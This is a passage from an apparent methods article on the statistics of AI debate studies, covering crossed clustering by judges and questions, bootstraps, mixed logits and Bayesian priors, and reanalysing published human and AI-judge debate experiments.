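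The method needs many clusters in both groupings. Cameron and colleagues recommend a t distribution with degrees of freedom one less than the smaller number of clusters, which gives 19 for the example's 20 judges. One of their simulations crosses 20 clusters with 50, like the example, but with much stronger correlation. A nominal 5% test that assumed independence gave false alarms 50.8% of the time. With the t distribution, the two-way method's false alarm rate stayed below 9% except in designs where one grouping had only 10 clusters. With 10 clusters in each grouping, the rate was 12.6%, and increasing the second grouping to 100 lowered it only to 9.2%. A study with a dozen judges is close to this 10-cluster case, however many questions it has.

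Clustering by the wrong grouping was worse than not clustering in these simulations. The same paper shows the problem in real earnings data on 1,358,623 American women, to which the researchers added an invented law with no effect. The law's presence was correlated within states and within years. Tests that ignored clustering found an effect 93% of the time, tests with one-way clustering found one more than 17% of the time, and the two-way test found one 8.9% of the time.

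Subtracting the third variance can produce a negative result, mainly when there are very few clusters and little need to cluster in both directions. The suggested fallback is the largest one-way standard error.

Questions about the same story also share a source text. Each question belongs to only one story, so questions are nested within stories, and the analyst should cluster by the larger unit, the story, as well as by judge. If the 50 varied questions come from ten stories, and half of the variance between questions lies between stories, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5.3 points because the study has only ten texts.

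### The pigeonhole bootstrap

Owen's method resamples both judges and questions. The analyst draws 20 judges with replacement, separately draws 50 questions with replacement, and keeps the drawn judges' verdicts on the drawn questions. If a judge is drawn twice and a question three times, that judge's verdict on that question counts six times. The analyst recomputes the accuracy, repeats the process, and takes the standard deviation of the resulting accuracies. If each judge answered only some of the questions, some of the drawn judge-question pairs will have no verdict.

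This bootstrap usually overstates the variance. In large, sparse datasets, the judge and question parts are nearly right, but the residual part is about three times its true size. Noise in individual verdicts makes averages differ between judges and between questions, so resampling judges and resampling questions each add that noise to the variance, and combining the two adds it a third time. For a complete table of 20 judges and 50 questions, Owen's exact formula gives a factor of 2.9 for the residual.

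| Standard error (points) | Questions differ by 5 points (SD) | Questions differ by 20 points (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Clustered by judge only | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Clustered by question only | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Two-way clustering | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The overstatement is worst when judges and questions vary little, because the residual then makes up more of the total. Owen suggests subtracting twice the variance from a bootstrap of single judgments, but notes that this too can produce a negative variance. In the example, the subtraction would overcorrect slightly, giving 2.2 and 3.3 points. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed data, so most teams should probably accept an interval that is somewhat too wide.

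Resampling single judgments instead can be far worse. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, the average film, weighted by its number of ratings, had about 56,200 ratings. A bootstrap of single ratings would therefore understate the films' part of the variance by a factor of about 56,000. Even with its larger variance estimate, the pigeonhole bootstrap confirmed a difference of only 0.02 points between ratings made on Sundays and on Tuesdays.

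Debate studies may have a third crossed factor, the debaters, since a few skilled debaters can argue before many judges. In *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, Owen and Eckles (2011) extend the method to any number of factors by resampling each one independently.

### A logistic model with crossed effects

A mixed logit can describe the same structure if it has a random effect for each question as well as each judge. If p_jq is the chance that judge j is right on question q,

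ln[p_jq/(1 − p_jq)] = β₀ + β₁x + u_j + v_q

where x is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy. The judge effects u_j have mean zero and variance σ_u², and the question effects v_q have mean zero and variance σ_v². The model has no separate residual term, because the chance in each verdict comes from the probability p_jq itself.

The variances are easiest to interpret as changes in accuracy. Suppose σ_u² is 0.27, as in the running example, σ_v² is 1, and an average judge gets an average question right 80% of the time in consultancy. A judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 70% of the time on the average question. An average judge would be right about 60% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder than average. Averaged over all judges and questions, accuracy is only about 75%, because hard questions lower accuracy more than easy ones raise it. Percentage-point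 results from such a model should therefore come from averaging its predictions over judges and questions, not from converting β₀ alone.

The equation assumes that debate changes every judge's log-odds by the same β₁. When judges work under several protocols, the model also needs a random slope, a term that lets the effect of the protocol vary between judges:

ln[p_jq/(1 − p_jq)] = β₀ + (β₁ + w_j)x + u_j + v_q

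The variance of w_j is the logit counterpart of τ², the variance of the protocol's effect across judges. If the same questions appear under both protocols, the model also needs a protocol slope for each question, because debate may help more on some questions than on others.

Leaving out the judge's slope brings back much of the original error. With the twelve judges each seeing 125 debates and 125 consultancies, all on separate questions, a model without the slope gives false alarms about 13% of the time at the nominal 5% level if τ is 4 points. If τ is 9 points, roughly what the model fitted by Michael and colleagues implied for human debate against human consultancy, the rate is about 35%. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, found the same problem in simulated psychology experiments, where models with only intercepts gave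 too many false alarms. For confirmatory tests, they advise including every random effect that the design justifies.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that such maximal models can lose power, and prefer to use the data to choose which random effects to keep. Choosing this way is risky with a dozen judges, because a test will often miss real variation in the protocol's effect, and the analyst would then drop a slope that belongs in the model.

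### Singular fits and narrow intervals

Even with the slope in the equation, the software may estimate it poorly. Sometimes the best-fitting variance is exactly zero, or the best-fitting correlation between a judge's general skill and slope is exactly 1 or −1. Statisticians call this a singular fit, and it usually means the data can't support so many parameters. With two protocols, the judge effects have three parameters, two variances and a correlation. With four protocols they have ten, which is a lot to estimate from twelve judges.

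As with ρ, a variance estimate of zero from a small panel is weak evidence that the true variance is zero. In a linear version of the model with twelve judges, a true τ of 4 points would by chance produce an estimate of zero about one time in six. The standard error would then fall from 1.8 to 1.4 points, as if the analyst had left the slope out. The t-test on the judges' differences avoids this problem.

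With few judges, intervals from mixed logits are usually too narrow even when the fit isn't singular. Standard software treats the estimated judge variance as exact, and the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, makes that estimate slightly too low. In balanced data, the basic cluster-robust formula has the same two problems, so the mixed logit's false-alarm rate is again close to 9%.

### Bayesian hierarchical models

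In a Bayesian model, the analyst gives the judge variance a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. The model combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution. The interval for accuracy then averages over the plausible judge variances instead of relying on a single value. With few judges, this widens the interval, much as using the t distribution does.

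Some AI evaluations already work this way. *LearnLM* (2024), a paper on a version of Google's Gemini for teaching, used hierarchical regressions because each expert had assessed each system several times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a general software package that the UK AI Security Institute built for AI evaluations. One of its examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The statistical model has crossed effects for the AI system and the task, and slopes that let the benefit of more reasoning vary by system and task difficulty. Replacing systems with judges, tasks with questions and reasoning effort with protocol would give a model much like the one above.

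The prior matters most for quantities that the data contain little information about, such as the variance between a few judges. HiBayES often uses half-normal priors (the positive half of a normal distribution) for standard deviations on the logit scale. Several of its priors have a scale of 0.1, while others have 0.5 or 1. The next table gives a rough calculation for the twelve judges in the running example under each scale.

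| Scale of the prior | Estimated standard deviation between judges (logit scale) | 95% margin for a typical judge's accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | ± 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | ± 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.58 | ± 5.6 |

The two wider priors give intervals close to the t-test's ± 5.4. The narrowest treats a standard deviation above 0.2 as very unlikely, so it lowers the estimate and makes the interval about 40% shorter. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but a scale of 0.1 can be strong. In one of their examples, they apply it to the spread between two domains, coding and reasoning, in which an AI model scored 47% and 84%. On the logit scale, each score is about 0.9 from the midpoint between them, or nine times the prior's scale. Luettgau and colleagues defend priors because analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them, and they recommend simulating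 data from the prior to check that it is reasonable. For a small panel of judges, the analyst should also report the result under at least one wider prior.

HiBayES has another rule that would work badly with few judges. It treats two systems as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. A protocol with only three judges could have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, and it would then count as equivalent to almost any other protocol just because it had too little data. It is safer to compute the posterior distribution of the difference between the protocols and check whether it excludes differences large enough to matter.

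*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which also uses the HiBayES package, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap. As the amount of data varied, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. This stability is an advantage when data are expensive to collect, but it doesn't by itself show that the estimates are right, because a strong prior also keeps estimates from changing.

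## What published debate studies show when judges are counted

Four studies from 2023 to 2026 compared debate with consultancy using human judges. Three of them each had 19 to 68 people judge hundreds of sessions, while the fourth had 507 people judge one session each. The first three all found debate about 10 points more accurate and reported the difference as statistically significant. When judges are counted instead of sessions, the evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others.

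Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions in 2023, with human experts arguing in 250 of them and GPT-4 in the rest. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo was the expert in every test-phase session that human judges saw. These models are now several generations old, so the findings about AI debaters are out of date, but generalising from 19 or 21 judges is still a problem.

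*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 judges on claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a randomly chosen side, and then answered again.

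| Study | Judges | Judgments (debate, consultancy) | Accuracy (debate, consultancy) | Reported p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 19 | 154, 96 | 84%, 74% | 0.04 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, static | 21 | about 238 each | 88%, 78% | 0.001 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, interactive | 21 | about 238 each | 88%, 78% | 0.048 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 for debate, 68 for consultancy | 448 each | 70.1%, 60.0% | below 0.01 |

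A protocol can be static, where the judge reads a finished transcript, or interactive, where the judge can ask questions between rounds. The 78% for consultancy combines both versions.

### How much clustering each result can absorb

A reader without the judge-level data can still work out how large the design effect would have to be to make each result non-significant. If the two accuracies differ by z naive standard errors, and the design effect D makes the true variance D times the naive one, then they differ by z/√D true standard errors. The difference is no longer significant at the 5% level when D exceeds (z/1.96)², which can be called the tipping design effect.

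The figures below are rough calculations from the published numbers and do not appear in the papers. They assume that each judge in a study made the same number of judgments.

| Comparison | Tipping design effect | ρ needed if each protocol had its own judges | Spread in debate's advantage needed if judges did both (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | 1.07 | 0.013 | 7 |
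| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, static | 2.8 | 0.18 | 22 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, interactive | 1.02 | 0.002 | 4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2.6 | 0.24 | 30 |

If each protocol had separate judges, a ρ of 0.013 would be enough to overturn the result of Michael and colleagues, and a ρ near zero would overturn the interactive result. But most of the judges in these studies worked under both protocols, so their general skill largely cancels out when the protocols are compared. The last column fits that design better. It gives the standard deviation across judges of debate's advantage over consultancy (τ in the earlier comparison of designs), assuming a ρ of 0.042 as in the running example.

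The only published estimate of that spread is about 9 points, implied by the mixed logit that Michael and colleagues fitted. If the same spread applied everywhere, the p-value would be about 0.06 for their comparison and 0.09 for the interactive one. It would stay below 0.005 for the static comparison and for Rahman and colleagues' result. Clustering is therefore a serious threat to the first two results and a minor one to the other two.

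### A borderline result from 19 judges

The p-value of 0.04 comes from a proportion test, and the published percentages are enough to reproduce it. Michael and colleagues labelled every wrong verdict with its causes, and the percentages they report for those causes are consistent with 24 mistakes in human debates and 25 in human consultancies. That makes 130 correct verdicts out of 154 in debates and 71 out of 96 in consultancies, and gives a p-value of 0.043. With a continuity correction, which some statistical software applies by default, the same test gives 0.06. The result is therefore borderline even when every session is treated as independent.

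Michael and colleagues state in a footnote that their tests assume independence and that this is "not strictly true". They drew several questions from each story, repeated some questions, and had a different mix of participants in each setting. They ran two checks on whether this mattered.

The first check compared the variance of verdicts on the same story, or on the same question, with the variance of verdicts overall. If some stories were much harder than others, verdicts on the same story would vary less. For human debates, the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories. For human consultancies, it was 0.20 overall and 0.19 within stories. This is mildly reassuring about stories, but each had only two or three judgments. The paper doesn't report the same check for judges, and at two decimal places it would have been too coarse to help. With a ρ of 0.04, the variance within judges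 would be about 0.126 for human debates, which also rounds to 0.13.

The second check, the mixed logit, put human consultancy 0.7 below human debate on the logit scale (p = 0.0487). For an average judge, that is a fall in accuracy from about 86% with debate to 75% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues concluded that the difference was still significant after controlling for changes in the pool of judges.

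That conclusion depends on which distribution they used to calculate the p-value. A p-value of 0.0487 corresponds to 1.97 standard errors under a normal distribution. For the same estimate, a t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of judges, gives a p-value of about 0.06. Even 18 may be too many, because the team added consultancy late and its staff changed during the study. If only ten of the participants had judged consultancies, nine degrees of freedom would be more appropriate and the p-value would be about 0.08.

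The model also has no terms for stories, questions or debaters. Debaters could matter a lot, because the same 19 people wrote the arguments. Usually two or three of them read a given story and debated its questions in front of the others. A few unusually persuasive people could have affected many verdicts, and adding judges wouldn't average out their influence.

The two judges with perfect records in human debates also strongly affect the result. Without their 36 debates, debate accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, and its lead over consultancy shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, with a naive p-value of about 0.3. Removing the best judges necessarily lowers debate accuracy, and this calculation still includes any consultancies they judged.

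The best estimate of debate's advantage is still about 10 points. With a 9-point spread between judges and a t distribution, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 22 points. The study is encouraging evidence for debate but does not establish the advantage on its own.

The sessions with AI experts provide even less information. Accuracy was 78% in AI debates and 80% in AI consultancies, and Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. With 87 and 76 sessions, even the naive margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. The judge variance for AI consultancy is very roughly estimated at 2.8. That would mean a judge one standard deviation below average is right about half the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average is right about 97% of the time.

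### Twenty-one judges and the same 47 questions

The design of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* avoids several of these problems. In the test phase, the researchers gave all 21 judges the same 47 questions in random order. Each judge saw each question once, in one of the four versions, assigned by a Latin square (a scheme for balanced rotation). Judges received no feedback after their initial training, so they had less opportunity to improve during the test. The study collected 953 of the 987 judgments it would have had if every judge had finished.

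Since the judges did nearly equal amounts of work under each protocol, the effective number of judges is close to 21. Differences in the judges' general skill cancel out almost completely, and so does much of the variation in question difficulty. The paper lacks a test that uses this structure, or at least a description of the test it used. It gives the p-values of 0.001 and 0.048 without naming a test beside them.

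A rough check suggests that the test treated all judgments as independent, even those from the same judge. With about 238 independent judgments per version, those p-values would correspond to gaps of about 12 and 6.5 points, an average of about 9. The observed gap averaged about 10 points across the static and interactive versions. Allowing for rounding, that fits an ordinary test of proportions, but a different test could have given similar p-values.

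If each p-value came from a normal distribution, using a t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom instead would raise the static result's p-value from 0.001 to about 0.004 and the interactive result's from 0.048 to about 0.06. The static result would still be well below 0.05, but the interactive result would be above it, even before allowing for any variation in how much debate helps different judges.

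The paper plots each judge's accuracy as a separate point, with the static and interactive versions combined, and reports that the points are closer together for debate than for consultancy. The researchers attribute this difference to sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, where accuracy varied widely between judges.

Part of that pattern is chance. Each judge gave about 23 verdicts on debates and 23 on consultancies. If all the judges were equally good, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points in debate scores and 8 or 9 in consultancy scores, because accuracy near 78% is noisier than near 88%. If the consultancy scores vary more than luck explains, some judges are much better than others at resisting a dishonest consultant, and debate must help some people more than others.

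The published numbers also provide some evidence about whether errors cluster by question. Each question received between four and eight judgments under each version, and the researchers combined them by vote. With six votes on a question, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95 and 98%, depending on the voting method. If errors were independent, a simple majority of six, with ties settled at random, would be right almost 99% of the time. So most mistakes in debate were not shared by everyone who judged the question. But the system generated a new transcript for each judge, so we can't tell whether voting corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

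Before the test phase, the same pool of judges gave 2,362 judgments in seven smaller experiments. The researchers varied the debaters, the prompts and the length of the arguments, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one set of questions or one prompt, but weak evidence that it would hold with other judges, because all the experiments used people who had passed the same screening.

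The project collected 6,476 judgments altogether. With a ρ of 0.042, 21 people can provide at most about 500 effective judgments on the accuracy of a single protocol, however many they make.

### When the judges change between phases

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the number of judges is less of a concern than which judges worked under each protocol. All 68 did consultancies first, averaging 6.6 sessions each. The researchers then chose the 51 debate judges, who averaged 8.8 sessions each, from those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice, and either difference could have raised their accuracy.

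The paper doesn't name the test behind its main p-value, but it gives a test statistic for a related result. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct first answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates (z = −4.21). A two-proportion test that treats every session as independent gives exactly this z value. The same test gives a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference in final accuracy, consistent with the reported "p < 0.01". The main test therefore probably didn't account for each judge having several sessions.

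Rahman and colleagues did allow for repeated judging when they studied prior beliefs, by fitting three mixed logits with a random effect for each participant. One model covers both protocols and includes a term for the protocol, so they could have used it to test debate against consultancy while accounting for judges. They instead report its interaction between protocol and belief. The model does not let the protocol's effect vary between participants, so its standard error for the protocol would probably still be too small.

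That interaction matters for one of the paper's main claims. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, which was significant, and by 4.7 points among skeptical judges, which wasn't. The difference between those two gains was not significant (interaction p = 0.13), so the results don't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more.

The judges' first answers help separate the effect of debate from that of selection. Before reading any arguments, judges were right 63.2% of the time in the debate phase and 61.4% in the consultancy phase, so the selected group didn't start with much better knowledge. Accuracy then rose by 6.9 points in debate and fell by 1.3 points in consultancy.

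Comparing changes in accuracy is fairer than comparing final accuracies, but the result is less certain. The published counts give a difference of 8.3 points between the two changes, with a naive p-value of about 0.03. The tipping design effect is only 1.3, compared with 2.6 for final accuracy. With separate judges for each protocol, a ρ of about 0.04 would produce a design effect of that size. Changes in accuracy may cluster less than accuracy itself because they remove the effect of what a judge already knew, but they still reflect skill at weighing arguments, which the researchers selected for.

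A caption also gives "p < 0.01" next to the 1.3-point fall in consultancy, which is inconsistent with the same counts. The judges corrected 79 wrong answers and abandoned 85 correct ones, a split that chance would easily produce (p is about 0.6). The caption's p-value must refer to another comparison or be a mistake. For debate, the split was 74 to 43, which is significant at the 1% level if sessions are independent.

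Claims are a second source of clustering. The 896 sessions covered at most 121 claims, an average of about seven sessions per claim, and the mixed logits have no term for the claim. If some claims were easier to resolve through debate than others, the standard errors would need to account for that.

### One debate per person

In their October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues avoided repeated judging by assigning each participant to one condition and one session. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 10 unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Each topic had 10 narrower questions. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

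Among people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The percentages imply 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many people changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. Carro and colleagues adjusted the p-value for the number of tests they ran.

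This result, however, compares people's answers before and after a debate, not debate with consultancy. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is consistent with 41 and then 39 correct answers from 80 people. Final accuracy in the debate and consultancy groups differs by 9 points, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.24.

The debate group's low starting point also complicates the result. The group started at 41%, probably partly by bad luck, since guessing between two options gives 50% and the other four groups all started between 50 and 52%. If reading a debate only made people guess again, their accuracy would still tend to rise towards 50%. The group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly above 50%.

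Two other groups in the same study also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with other people or AI models. Adding them gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A result that far above 50% would be very unlikely if they were guessing. The combined group also beat consultancy by about 10 points, but with only 80 people in consultancy, the p-value for that difference is about 0.11. So the study provides good evidence that debates helped people, but only weak evidence that debate is better than consultancy.

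Avoiding repeated judging doesn't remove other kinds of dependence. All the participants answered questions on the same 10 topics, so about nine people in the group of 92 shared each topic. McNemar's test treats these people as independent. Treating the adjusted p-value of 0.028 as an ordinary one gives a tipping design effect of about 1.3. A correlation of 0.03 between people on the same topic would be enough to produce a design effect of that size.

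In another condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Carro and colleagues did cluster by topic here, using a bootstrap. Final accuracy was 58.4%, with a 95% interval from 49 to 67%. The naive interval would be about 48 to 69%, so topics don't seem to have added much variance. But with only ten topics to resample, the bootstrap interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

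Clustering is unavoidable when people deliberate, because their answers are no longer independent. In one condition, two to four participants discussed the debate in a room with a neutral coordinator, then answered again individually. Carro and colleagues therefore used versions of their tests that treat the room as the cluster. Discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

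The study's highest human accuracy came from combining individual answers by vote. Weighting votes by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3%, and an ordinary majority vote raised it from 43.1 to 62.5%. Both results also have a p-value of 0.028. Carro and colleagues computed them from the answers of people who had already taken part in the debate and deliberation conditions, so they depend on many of the same people as the finding for single judges and do not separately confirm it.

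Using each person once also limits what a study can show. These participants had no chance to practise, whereas the 21 judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* had weeks of experience. A laboratory that plans to employ trained overseers would care more about results from experienced judges. A study with one session per person also can't measure how much judges differ in skill, because a single verdict could reflect either skill or luck.

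### What a reanalysis needs

Michael and colleagues released a dataset of their debates for training AI models, Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues link to data and code, and the code for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* has been released. To account for judges, an analyst needs one row per judgment, with an ID that stays the same for each judge. Each row should also record the protocol, question, story or topic, date and whether the verdict was correct. For consultancies, it should record whether the expert was defending the right answer.

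The most useful reanalysis differs between studies. For the 21 judges with balanced workloads, it would replace the unnamed tests with a t-test or sign-flip test on each judge's difference between debate and consultancy, run separately for the static and interactive versions. The analyst should weight honest and dishonest consultancies equally, as the researchers did.

That method works less well for the data from Michael and colleagues. Up to 19 people judged the 96 human consultancies, so some judges may have only one or two, and a single verdict would change such a judge's difference by 50 or 100 points. A mixed logit with a t distribution would use the data better. The analyst should add effects for debaters and stories if the model can estimate them, and repeat the analysis leaving out one judge at a time.

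For the study by Rahman and colleagues, the first step is to drop the 17 people who did only consultancies. Comparing each of the other 51 with themselves would reduce the bias from differences between selected and unselected judges. But the researchers chose these people after seeing how they had handled consultancies, so luck in those sessions could still bias the comparison. Practice could also affect the results, because everyone did consultancies first. For the study by Carro and colleagues, the analyst could average the changes in people's answers within each of the ten topics and test those ten averages.

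### What the papers disclose

| Study | Judgments per judge | Accuracy per judge | Clustering in the main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | Combined total for the two best judges | 100% for the best two, at least 90% for the top half | None; judge effects in a follow-up model |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | Approximately equal | One point per judge in a figure | Not stated |
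| Rahman and colleagues | Averages for each protocol | Not reported | Not stated; judge effects in the models of belief |
| Carro and colleagues | One session each | Not applicable | None for single judges; rooms for deliberation |

Michael and colleagues are the most open about the assumption behind their main test and the only ones to publish estimates of how much judges vary. But they don't report how many people judged each kind of session, which determines the degrees of freedom for their closest result. They also say that the top half of judges were right at least 90% of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many debates each person judged. For example, a judge with a true accuracy of 84% who judged eight debates would get them all right about a quarter of the time.

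*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* comes closest to reporting on individual judges. Its figure would be more useful as a table of 21 rows with separate columns for the static and interactive versions, since one of those results is much better supported than the other. Rahman and colleagues describe how they chose the judges for the debate phase only in an appendix. Their main text reports 68 judges and 896 sessions but doesn't mention that 17 of the 68 judged no debates.

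## When the few judges are AI models

AI models can judge debates quickly and cheaply, so a study that uses them may have tens of thousands of judgments but very few judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, just eight models made all 75,000 or more machine decisions. Google developed three of them, OpenAI two (GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o), and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4), Meta and Alibaba one each.

### Eight models and a claim about AI judges

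As in the human experiment, each model answered before and after reading a debate. The researchers showed the debates on all 100 questions in two versions, with the order of the arguments swapped, so each model gave nearly 200 verdicts.

| Judge model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | +5.6 | 0.044 |
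| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −24.8 | below 0.01 |

The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also lost accuracy, but not significantly.

Each p-value in the table comes from a test of whether one model's accuracy would change in the same direction on other questions. None tests a claim about AI judges in general, although the paper's title refers to "weaker AI models" without naming any. A general claim has to be tested with only one number per model, its change in accuracy. Among the five proprietary models, the average change is almost exactly zero and the standard deviation is 4.5 points, so a t-test gives a 95% interval of about −5.6 to +5.7 points. Adding Gemma moves the average to about −4 and widens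 the margin to ±11. Accuracy rose for two of the eight models and fell for six, and eight flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

Chance in the individual verdicts would produce a spread of only about 2 points among the five proprietary models, so debate probably affects them differently. Gemma's loss of 25 points shows that debate doesn't help every AI judge, but eight models are too few to estimate the average effect on AI judges with any precision.

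Even the results for single models are less certain than they look. Carro and colleagues used standard paired tests because judgments on the same topic were nearly uncorrelated, with an intraclass correlation of at most 0.04. But each model gave about 20 verdicts on each of only ten topics, and with that many verdicts per topic, a correlation of 0.04 would produce a design effect of 1.8. A before-and-after test depends instead on the correlation between changes of verdict, which could be higher or lower.

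The two versions of each debate are a more obvious source of dependence. The published figures for GPT-5.2 are consistent with 13 corrected answers and 2 abandoned ones, which gives a p-value of 0.007 before adjusting for the number of tests. If both versions of a debate nearly always had the same effect, those 15 changes would come from only eight questions, and the p-value would be 0.07.

Only Claude Sonnet 4 judged consultancies, so the study's comparison of debate with consultancy has one AI judge. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% in consultancies, and its final accuracy was about the same in debates. We can't tell from one judge how the comparison would vary between models.

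Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss the debates in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed five models, and lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. These changes differed significantly (p < 0.001) in an analysis that clusters by question. Clustering this way accounts for variation between questions, but not for how the result might change if the single-model panels used a different model. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so, as the paper acknowledges, the benefit can't be attributed to the mix of models alone.

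### What population a model belongs to

The twelve people in the running example could represent everyone whom the same advertisement and test would have recruited. Researchers instead pick AI models from a short list of well-known products, made by companies that use similar methods and data.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a researcher can safely generalise results to the model tested, with the same settings and similar prompts. Generalising to all language models is harder because they are not independent. Many were trained on the same collections of web pages, and newer ones were also trained on synthetic data. Different personas of one model are not independent either, so giving a model a new persona doesn't add a judge.

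The choice of judge population can change a result greatly. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used nine judge models to score the answers of 42 AI systems and calculated how reliably a single judge could tell the systems apart. Reliability here is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With unlimited questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills, a single judge's reliability could reach at most 0.60 if the judge came from the full set of nine, and at most 0.80 if it came from the six current models in the set. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a second copy of a model already in the set, run on a different provider's service.

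Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undefined unless the paper states its "judge universe", and warns that even the six current models are not independent draws from a population, since three come from each of two companies. A claim about "weaker AI judges" needs a similar definition, such as all models from a given year that score below the debater on a named benchmark. The average effect in the table above would be about zero or clearly negative, depending on whether that definition includes small models like Gemma.

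*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) suggests using at least 20 models for stable estimates of how models vary. With fewer than five, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of the models tested. Eight models fall between these rough cutoffs, so a t-test on one number per model is possible but will detect only large effects.

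### Repeated verdicts by one model on one question

Verdicts by AI models can be correlated because one model judges the same question several times, because one model's habits affect its verdicts on all questions, or because different models get the same questions wrong. Only the second source corresponds to clustering by person in human studies. An analyst who confuses these sources may collect more data that doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

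Researchers often ask an AI model the same question repeatedly, and its answers can vary from one run to the next. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that these runs may be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on whether a proposed answer to a reasoning problem was correct. Each model judged 250 items under three prompts, ten times each, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the 150 items from the easier part of the benchmark, the correlation between repeated verdicts (ρ) ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the usual formula, ten such verdicts are worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Larger models were not noticeably more or less consistent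 than smaller ones.

More repeats hardly help, because the effective number of verdicts can't exceed 1/ρ. With the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89 for the model with the least correlated verdicts, and from 1.116 to 1.123 for the model with the most correlated ones. A majority vote has the same problem. In the paper's simulations with ten verdicts per item, the majority was right 99.6% of the time when verdicts were independent. When ρ was 0.90, it was right 86.5% of the time, the same as a single verdict.

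Suppose the twelve judges in the running example were AI models with the same accuracies, and the team asked each model every question ten times. The study would have 30,000 judgments, and the naive standard error would fall from 0.73 to 0.23 points. If ten repeats carry as much information as 1.2 independent verdicts, the true standard error would fall only from 2.47 to 2.45 points. The safest approach is to average the repeats before computing the standard error, leaving one number for each model on each question.

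Repeated judgments can also look more consistent than they are. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned an exact copy of an earlier response, because the service relaying requests to the models had stored it. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges almost always give the same answer.

### Different models wrong on the same questions

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them can provide fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Treating each item as a cluster of nine verdicts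 gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

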